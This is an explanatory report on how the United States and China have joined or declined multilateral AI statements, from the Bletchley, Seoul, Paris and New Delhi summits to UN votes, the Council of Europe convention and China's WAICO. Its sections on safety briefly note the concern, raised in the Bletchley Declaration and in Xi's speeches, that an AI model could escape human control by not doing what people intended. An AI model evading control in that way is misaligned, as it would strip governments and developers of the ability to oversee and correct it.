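# The United States and China in multilateral AI statements: what they have joined, what they have declined, and what their commitments amount to

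## What a multilateral AI statement is and how a country joins one

A multilateral AI statement is a text on artificial intelligence that three or more governments issue jointly, under a title such as declaration, call to action, blueprint or resolution. Governments have issued many of them since 2019, on civil AI as well as on weapons. Almost none of these texts creates an obligation under international law. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, call China and the United States "the two leading AI powers". Each has joined some of the texts and declined to join others.

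### Binding and non-binding texts

A treaty is a written agreement by which states intend to create legal rights and duties for one another. That intention, rather than the title, determines whether a text is a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are only stating aspirations, as they did with the Rio Declaration of 1992. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is now working on non-binding agreements. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026), by the chair of the commission's drafting committee, provisionally defines such an agreement as a written one between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international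 law.

Lawyers look at the wording of a text to judge whether it is meant to be binding. In its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the US State Department advises negotiators to avoid treaty language by writing "participants" instead of "parties", and "should" or "intend to" instead of "shall" or "undertake". It also advises against "will", because American lawyers do not take that verb as proof that a text is non-binding.

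Joining a treaty also takes more steps than joining an AI declaration. Signing a treaty is usually only a first step. Where the treaty calls for ratification, a signature does not yet bind the state, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. It shows willingness to continue the process and creates a duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state becomes bound when it ratifies, which for a treaty in the American constitutional sense requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The UN Charter then requires members to register the treaty with the UN, which publishes it. An AI declaration has none of these later stages. A government tells the host that it endorses the text, and the host adds the country to the list. The press often calls this "signing", even when no one has signed the text.

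The one AI treaty available for comparison is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States signed it on 5 September 2024 but has not ratified it, and China is not among the 21 signatories listed in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, and was still the only signatory to have done so in October. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs all three of those ratifications more than two years after the first signatures.

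A treaty can also oblige its parties to report on what they do and to accept checks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has a standing organisation with inspectors and a network of tested laboratories. No AI summit declaration has created anything similar. American law does require the government to report some non-binding instruments to Congress and the public, as *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), explains. Since a 2022 amendment, the Secretary of State must send congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees the text of any non-binding instrument that could significantly affect US foreign policy, or that a senior member of either committee asks about in writing. The State Department must also publish this information within 120 days after the instrument becomes operative. The law exempts instruments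 that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so a declaration on military AI could be exempt from both requirements if the Pentagon concluded it under its own powers.

Governments prefer non-binding texts largely because they are quick to agree. In a 2025 submission to the International Law Commission, which CRS quotes, the United States said that such instruments offer flexibility and let states make political commitments "with minimal procedural or other requirements". They are also easy to leave, because a new administration that dislikes its predecessor's declaration has no treaty to withdraw from.

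Texts that are not legally binding can still matter. US regulations in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations) recognise documents that have "political or moral weight" but no legal force, such as the Final Act of the 1975 Helsinki conference on European security. CRS's *International Law and Agreements* likewise refers to "moral and political incentives for compliance". Provisions of a non-binding text can also become binding over time. Some provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which its drafters did not mean to be binding, reflected or later became customary law, the rules that states come to accept as binding through general practice.

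### The forums

Most of the statements come from a handful of settings:

- The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The host invites governments, companies and researchers, and offers governments a text to endorse.
- The REAIM summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, do the same for military uses. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, which met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026.
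- The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote. Its resolutions are recommendations to governments, although the Assembly can also set up UN bodies. Its First Committee handles disarmament and international security, and so takes the resolutions on weapons and military AI before the full Assembly does. The Assembly deals with civil AI separately.
- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of 1981 whose members meet in Geneva, has an expert group that has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. These are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The group works by consensus, which means that it adopts a text only if no participant objects.
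- APEC, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, brings together 21 economies around the Pacific, including the United States and China. Its leaders' declarations need consensus.
- The G20 consists of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. It too issues its leaders' declarations by consensus.

### How governments produce a text

At a summit, the host government writes the draft, usually shows it to the guests beforehand, and then opens it for endorsement. Endorsing creates no legal duty and needs no vote in parliament, though critics can later quote the text against the government. Refusing is also easy, because the declaration goes ahead with whoever wants it, but the absence of a large country draws attention. China endorsed the Paris declaration of 2025, while the United States and Britain did not. Bruun and colleagues record that the British government gave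 national security and "global governance" as its reasons. Without a statement from the government concerned, a country's absence from the list is weak evidence of disagreement. Russia was also missing from the Paris list, but France had not invited it, and other countries may be missing from such a list only because their ministries have not finished reading the text.

In a negotiation by consensus, delegates go through a draft line by line until nobody objects, and the chair then declares it adopted. In the Geneva expert group, the chair keeps a "rolling text", which he updates as delegations read and reread it. Each government has to accept the whole document, including paragraphs it would have preferred to drop. A single objection can leave every participant without a text and the objector with the blame, so the threat of one is useful in bargaining. Governments use that threat in disputes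 over individual words. After more than ten years of talks, states in Geneva were still arguing in 2025 over whether the word "lethal" belonged in the description of the weapons under discussion.

When a text is adopted by consensus, a government that does not object is counted as agreeing, even if its support is weak. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted without a vote the rules for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A month later the United States rejected the Dialogue in the UN Security Council, and it did not attend the launch the next day. A government may let a text pass because it agrees or because it does not think opposing it is worthwhile, and the record of adoption does not show which.

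A recorded vote at the UN leaves much less doubt about where states stand, because the UN publishes how each one voted. A text passes by a majority, or by two-thirds on the most important questions, so neither the United States nor China can block it alone. The General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons of 1 December 2025 passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, although the United States voted against it and China abstained. A yes vote has few consequences for a government, but others can check it when the sponsors bring back a similar text the next year. The United States had voted for the 2024 version. A no vote puts a state on a short public list, which in 2025 also included Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The three figures add up to 177, so 16 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote. Some may have stayed away on purpose, and others may have had nobody in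 the room.

The United States and China also discuss AI in bilateral meetings, after which each may publish a read-out, its own account of the conversation. Read-outs are not multilateral statements, and the other side need not have agreed to them. Each government chooses its own wording, so it can include a point with little consequence beyond being quoted later, or decline one by leaving it out. An omission does not prove that nobody raised the subject, and a promise that appears in only one read-out is weak evidence that the other government made it. Matching sentences in both read-outs come closest to a joint text.

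### Joining in part

A government that agrees with only part of a statement, or cares more about taking part than about the text, has several options short of full support. It can attend the summit, speak, comment on drafts and then not endorse, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. It can also endorse late, since hosts tend to keep the list of endorsers open after the summit. This gives ministries time to clear the wording and lets a government join without the publicity of the closing day.

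States have more options at the UN. A state can co-sponsor a resolution by putting its name to the draft before the vote, which shows stronger support than voting yes. The Netherlands and South Korea found 66 co-sponsors for their resolution on military AI in December 2025. It then received 167 votes, so about a hundred states voted for it without co-sponsoring it. A state can also abstain, which withholds support without opposing the resolution. Governments decide separately on each resolution, so Poland and Türkiye could co-sponsor the one on military AI and, on the same day, abstain on the one about autonomous weapons.

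A state can also give an explanation of vote, a formal statement of why it voted as it did or which passages it does not accept. It can do this after voting yes or no, and it can make a similar statement when the Assembly adopts a text without a vote. The tally does not record these statements, so a government listed as supporting a resolution may have rejected one of its paragraphs. The nearest equivalents for treaties are reservations and declarations, which a state files when it signs or ratifies and which stay attached to its entry in the treaty record. For instance, when Norway signed the Council of Europe convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies as well.

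Signatory counts keep changing after a summit closes, so they need a date. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, had adopted the New Delhi declaration when it was released on 21 February 2026. By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). These totals include organisations as well as countries. The headline of the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) referred to "88 Countries", but the minister it cited had counted 86 countries and two organisations. The three later signatories raised the number of countries to 89. The comparable figure for the Paris declaration is 62, excluding the African Union and the EU, which also supported it.

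### The technology rivalry

The two governments negotiate these texts while competing over the technology itself. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and Fortune found that many people came to New Delhi hoping to stop a handful of them from keeping the benefits. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, government limits on selling goods abroad, to keep the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them out of China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the latest version, an interim final rule dated 16 November 2026, as aimed at other companies' data centres abroad. Chinese firms have rented computing power in such data centres to train their models. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, shipments of the chips to Singapore, Thailand,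 Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a US licence, unless an American company runs the data centre. Foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future restrictions. The rule also formally rescinded a Biden-era regulation that had extended licensing to much of the world and that the Trump administration had declined to enforce since early 2025. The new rule took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026), the day President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

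China's strongest counter-measure is its restriction of exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in high-performance magnets and much other equipment. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to the newsletter Global Rift in *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 it began to require case-by-case export licences for seven of the elements, and those controls remain in force. In October 2025 it added five more elements and extended the controls to foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as Washington does with chips. Beijing paused the October measures for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, while the two sides negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until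 January* (2026). China has also suspended a 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. That suspension ends on 27 January 2027, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), which added that the ban on sales of dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses) to American military users still stands.

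## What each government wants an international AI text to say

The US position on international AI texts has shifted with each change of president since 2019. China has had the same president throughout and has repeated many of the same demands in its documents from year to year, though its leaders now give more attention to safety.

### The United States before 2025

The first Trump administration supported shared principles for AI. In May 2019 it joined 41 other governments in adopting the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. These ask the people who build and use AI to respect human rights and democratic values, make their systems safe and transparent, and be accountable for the results. A month later the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them. But the administration already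 saw AI as a competition. A February 2019 executive order directed agencies to open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical AI technology from strategic competitors.

President Biden's administration, in office from January 2021 to January 2025, put more weight on safety and rights. In October 2022 it published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a voluntary guide to protecting the public from unsafe or discriminatory systems. Three days later it announced the first of the export controls on advanced chips. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The United States used the same three adjectives in the title of the General Assembly resolution it sponsored in March 2024.

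The Biden administration sought closer cooperation with governments it regarded as like-minded. It signed the Council of Europe convention, whose other non-European signatories include Canada, Israel and Japan, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. In November 2024 it also convened a network of government institutes that test advanced models for safety. China was not among the network's ten members.

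### American policy since January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the day he returned to office, and on 23 July 2025 his administration released its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*. Its first sentence says the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". A section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and others as bodies that had proposed frameworks for AI (full text in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The administration complained that too many of these efforts favoured burdensome regulation, or vague codes of conduct with "cultural agendas" that do not fit American values. In other cases, it argued, Chinese companies had gained influence and were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

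The plan instructs the State and Commerce departments to argue within these bodies for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This is the shortest official statement of what Washington now wants an international text to do. The plan does not tell American diplomats to leave the bodies.

Two months later, the United States took a harsher tone. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, he also called existential risk, the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival, an "ideological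 fixation", and grouped it with social equity and climate "catastrophism". The Stimson Center, also a Washington think tank, noted the change in tone from earlier American statements.

Kratsios (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, a speech delivered in New Delhi in February. He said AI governance "must be local" to serve the needs of particular peoples, and described the international efforts he opposed as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He compared AI with nuclear power, which he said was a source of abundance that countries had left unrealised for decades. He credited Vice President J. D. Vance's 2025 Paris speech with trying to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity, but doubted that the summits' change of theme since then was much more than cosmetic.

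Kratsios favoured rules for particular sectors and uses, and a national framework to protect children, intellectual property and workers. Although he rejected global governance, the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, so the administration evidently does not count every non-binding text as "governance". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that, according to Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, American officials were still talking with allies in June 2026 about joint responses to certain national security threats.

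Trump himself spoke about AI at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He called it "super intelligence", or SI, and, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), described it as the biggest technological change since the industrial revolution. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House pool reports, quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, an Associated Press report by Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), and the Anadolu Ajansı report both have "globalist" instead of "robust". The difference matters because an objection to "robust" regulation would extend to American rules, while an objection to "globalist" regulation leaves room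 for them. "Globalist" seems more likely, since it appears in more of the reports and matches what Kratsios had said about regulation at home. Trump also told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which governments had to manage very carefully.

All three administrations wanted American companies to lead, tried to keep sensitive technology from China and preferred to work with allies. In *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*, Kratsios (2025) presented the Action Plan to senators as a continuation of steps Trump took in 2018. The second Trump administration also kept the office Biden had created to test advanced models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

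The bigger change is in what the United States will accept in a shared text. The first Trump administration accepted language on human rights and safety in 2019, and the Biden administration demanded it. Since 2025 American officials have treated much of this vocabulary as an excuse for bureaucratic control. The Action Plan applied the same view at home when it told the government's standards institute to delete references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its guide to managing AI risks.

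### China since 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He was speaking in Beijing at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. In the initiative, China supported a larger voice for developing countries and talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. China called for AI to remain under human control, and asked states and companies that supply AI abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the receiving countries. It opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. The initiative did not name the United States, but the US government had tightened its controls on chip exports the day before Xi's announcement.

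China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. Its opening lines, reproduced in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), call AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". The plan also covers practical subjects such as computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and open-source software, and supports the UN as the main channel for governance. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) the same day at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

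WAICO has begun to acquire a legal basis through its founding agreement, which is a treaty, unlike the declarations that make up most of this record. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), 29 countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam signed two weeks later (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

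China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was still preparing to become fully operational. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's summary of the agreement mentions no limits on what members may build.

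The most recent full statement of Chinese policy is Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, delivered to the World AI Conference on 17 July, the day after the signing. Xi called for open-source development and shared technology, laws and early-warning systems to keep AI "always under human control", respect for different civilisations, and a consensus-based global framework "at an early date". He also asked governments to recognise the UN's role and to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. This last request was an indirect objection to American export controls.

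Nearly all of this was already in the 2023 initiative, with two exceptions. First, China wanted talks within the UN about a new institution in 2023, but it has now founded one itself, WAICO, based in Shanghai. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter but describes it as independent. Second, Xi spoke of measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified this as his first known reference to that danger specifically about AI. He had raised it in January when discussing future technologies in general.

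### Who should make the rules

Since 2025, the United States has held that national governments should govern AI and that industry should write the technical standards. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced an initiative for "industry-led" standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and promised that the United States would not impose global standards. The Action Plan, however, calls for the adoption of American AI systems, hardware and standards "throughout the world". The two statements are compatible if foreign customers choose the standards by buying American products. The administration describes its aim this way, and it objects to an international body choosing for those customers.

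In July Xi called for governments to align their "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards" more closely. China can pursue this at the UN, where developing countries are a majority, and through WAICO, which it hosts.

Both governments also appeal to sovereignty. Kratsios describes a sovereign country as one that owns and controls its AI systems, including those bought from American companies. In the DigiChina collection, Johanna Costigan points to a section on "respecting diverse governance models" in a new Chinese government initiative on AI agents. A sentence affirming each country's right to choose its own approach therefore suits both governments. Only China would favor giving a UN body authority over AI, and only the United States would favor endorsing a coalition of democracies, though less so now than under Biden.

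### Safety and human control

Chinese and American leaders differ less about whether AI is dangerous than their speeches suggest. The administration's Action Plan acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It calls for research into interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings) and control. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon help people mount cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons, and it directs CAISI to test for these risks with AI companies. On biosecurity, it anticipates working with allies so that other countries adopt the same safeguards. But it presents most of these risks as national security matters for American agencies and gives no role to a global body.

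China raises the same concern in its diplomacy. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said Xi had asked for coordination between the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. It also said Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but described no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

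"Human control" can also mean several things. Arcesati notes that in Chinese policy "controllability" may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She doubts that China's leaders share the fear of AI safety researchers abroad that a system could pursue goals its makers did not intend. An essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a day before Xi's speech, seemed to her to favour a wider definition that includes preserving human judgement and power. Because the phrase has all these meanings, a government can agree to it without accepting any particular limit on its own systems.

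### Development and access for poorer countries

The two sides largely agree that poorer countries risk missing out on AI. Xi warned in July of a "new historical injustice" if they do, and Kratsios said in New Delhi that developing countries were "falling behind", naming lack of finance and technical skill as particular obstacles.

China prefers a text that promises capacity building, meaning help with skills, computing power and infrastructure. In Shanghai Xi offered 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years. He also offered an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries and cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The training offer is modest for its audience, at 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the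 UN.

American officials talk instead about "adoption", by which they usually mean buying American technology. Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, told Asia-Pacific ministers in August 2025 that the United States wanted to be the "global partner of choice". In New Delhi he announced a new World Bank fund and AI programmes at four American agencies that finance exports and development. He also announced a branch of the Peace Corps, the US government's overseas volunteer service, that would send technical volunteers to countries importing American systems. He did not give a total for the funding. He expected "bilateral diplomacy" to deliver the results, so the American offer does not depend on a multilateral text.

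### Export controls and open models

The United States and China have hardly any common ground on export controls. The Trump administration's Action Plan described denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security. It proposed exploring the use of location features on chips to check that they had not reached countries of concern. It also proposed controlling components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines themselves. The administration wanted allies to follow American controls and not to "backfill" by selling China what American firms may not. If allies did so, the United States could use secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American licensing to certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology. The administration preferred to build such controls with groups of allies rather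 than rely only on treaty bodies.

Xi's phrase about "overstretching" national security would amount to a criticism of all this if it appeared in a joint text. China's case is weaker than it was in 2023, because it has since introduced its own export licences for rare earths and justified them on security grounds.

The two governments' policies are closer on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Xi encouraged open source in July, and the Action Plan also favours open models, on condition that America has leading ones "founded on American values". The administration argued that such models could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another DigiChina contributor, thinks Beijing is making the same calculation. She argues that the popularity of Chinese open models gives China a rare chance to make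 other countries dependent on its technology.

China may not keep this policy. Schaefer notes that large models are expensive to train, which tempts companies to charge for access, and that releasing stronger models carries more risk. Arcesati cites media reports that China might restrict foreign access to some of its open models. She is unsure whether the motive is safety or fear of leaking know-how.

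### Human rights and political values

The Biden administration, which was the main American advocate for human rights in international AI texts, signed the Council of Europe convention. Since it left office, neither Kratsios's speech in New Delhi nor Xi's speech in Shanghai has contained the phrase "human rights".

The Trump administration still has political demands, mostly about speech. The Action Plan requires the federal government to buy AI that is free from "top-down ideological bias". It also directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. In New Delhi, Kratsios offered partners American systems "without embedded political orthodoxies". So American negotiators could object to a text because it promotes equity or because it gives governments cover for censorship.

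Xi asks for AI that reflects "humanity's common values" and does not erode the "diversity of world civilizations". The first phrase commits China to little, because nobody has to specify the values. The second protects governments from outside criticism of how they use AI at home. Costigan doubts that China would apply the diversity principle consistently. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government's data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters to depend less on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this.

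### Military use

China has called for restraint in military AI in general terms. In a December 2021 position paper, it urged states, especially major powers, not to use military AI to pursue absolute military advantage. In the 2023 initiative, it asked them to be prudent and responsible. Xi did not mention military AI in Shanghai.

In 2023 the Biden administration tried to set standards of conduct for armed forces through a political declaration that other governments were invited to join. The Trump administration has shifted the emphasis to speed. One heading in its Action Plan is "Drive Adoption of AI within the Department of Defense", and the plan also requires regular comparisons of how the United States and its rivals use AI in national security. The administration still told the department to "continue to refine" its existing frameworks for responsible AI.

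The United States and China each want freedom to develop military AI while the other is developing it, so neither gains much from a text with precise limits. Neither endorsed the declaration at the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña.

### The case for each position and the suspicion of it

The American case rests partly on the speed of the technology. A text that takes two years to negotiate may regulate systems nobody still uses. Heavy rules also favour large companies that can afford to comply. Kratsios made this point in New Delhi, where he said that a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also argued that central control in the name of safety could serve tyranny. A defender of his position could add that no current declaration provides for inspections, so signing one restrains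 only governments that already intended to behave well. But speed is also a reason to cooperate, since governments that have never discussed a risk will find it harder to respond together when it appears.

Chinese leaders suspect that the United States uses security as a justification for keeping its lead in AI. The phrase "global dominance" in the US Action Plan supports that suspicion. Kratsios replies that American companies sell systems that partner countries will own outright. "They build it; it's yours", he told the audience in New Delhi. He also pointed out that Trump had dropped Biden's rule placing countries such as India in a second tier for access to chips.

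That reply has been less convincing since November 2026. That month's chip rule covers Indonesia and Brazil, both founding members of WAICO, although they joined before the rule appeared. Washington can defend the rule as a way to stop Chinese firms from getting round the controls, but the rule exempts data centres run by American companies, which also favours those companies over local operators.

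The case for China's position is that most countries have no leading AI company and no say over those that exist, while the risks cross borders, so a forum open to every state gives them at least a voice. Schaefer thinks WAICO is more attractive than most of the technology organisations China has tried to found before, because many developing countries cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules they had no part in writing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), Guterres and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand commended China's contribution to AI governance, though this is the host's account of what its guests said.

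American officials wrote in the Action Plan that they suspect China of using international bodies to spread its surveillance technology and political system. Some outside analysts also see a commercial and strategic motive. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, describes Xi's approach as AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance, and Schaefer regards WAICO as a way to bring the developing world onto Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group explains China's new attention to safety in less hostile terms. She argues that officials in Beijing saw the dangers of advanced models as distant when Chinese models lagged behind. Now that those models are close to the frontier, she says, China needs to address the dangers if it wants other countries to accept it as a leader. She leaves open whether China will act.

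Xi responded to such suspicions by saying that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo performance by one country. Costigan thinks American policymakers tend to dismiss such language, but that it was not written for them. For a government without a frontier AI company, China's motives may matter less than whether the training places and computing power arrive. Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries join WAICO before she believes it is gaining ground. By November, 37 of the 38 founders had yet to ratify.

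## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Between November 2023 and February 2026, the four AI summits produced five main texts for governments to endorse. The United States endorsed four and China three, and both endorsed the first and the latest.

| Summit | Text | United States | China | Endorsers when published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | 28 countries and the EU |
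| Seoul, 21 May 2024 | Leaders' declaration | Endorsed | Not on the list | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, 22 May 2024 | Ministerial statement | Endorsed | Not on the list | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined | Endorsed | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | 86 countries and two organisations |

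### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the first summit to discuss the risks of the most powerful AI systems. Britain capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. As host, the British government drafted the declaration and announced the agreement on the first day (UK Government, 2023), so the guests must have settled the wording before they arrived.

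The invitation to China divided Sunak's party. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to him shortly before the summit asking him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control. Sunak answered in a speech on 26 October that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who told the other delegates that countries of every size had an equal right to develop and use AI.

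China did not take part in the second-day session on testing AI models for safety, which Sunak chaired. The chair's statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither China nor any Chinese company is on the list.

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is mostly about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, and some narrower systems that could do harm. The signatories were concerned that people might misuse a model on purpose, or that a model might escape proper control because it does not do what people intended. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. They warned of a potential for "serious,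 even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

Some of the press overstated the Bletchley Declaration's warning. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had agreed that AI poses a potentially catastrophic risk "to humanity", words that are not in the declaration. The declaration still has the strongest language on danger of any summit text both powers have endorsed. China accepted its warning about "issues of control" more than two years before Xi Jinping's first known remark about loss of control of AI. The United States accepted its reference to catastrophic harm, but less than two years later Kratsios dismissed existential risk at the UN.

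The commitments are much milder than the warnings, and no government promised to stop or delay anything. Signatories agreed to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop policies "across our countries" to deal with them, though these policies could differ with national circumstances and laws. They supported an international network of research on frontier safety and agreed to meet again in 2024. They also said that the companies building the most powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to test them, but agreed only to "encourage" those companies to be open about their plans.

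Neither power therefore had much to lose by endorsing the text, and each could find its own policy in it. President Biden had signed his executive order on AI safety two days before the summit opened. China could point to the passages on the digital divide, capacity building for developing countries and an "inclusive" global dialogue. It also accepted the declaration's references to human rights, which were general and unenforceable. New Zealand joined in October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

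### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. Leaders met online on 21 May and ministers met the next day, and each meeting produced its own text. The United States endorsed both texts, while China endorsed neither.

The leaders' declaration was open to a small group. Its annex, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), names Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. The same eleven took part in the safety-testing session at Bletchley Park. So China's absence from the declaration probably reflects who was in that group more than a decision about the wording.

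China would in any case have found parts of the wording awkward. The leaders called for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights", according to the text on the Canadian prime minister's website. They also supported the government AI safety institutes that several of them had founded, and agreed to link them. China Daily (2024), a Chinese state newspaper, reported the plan for an international network on the science of AI safety.

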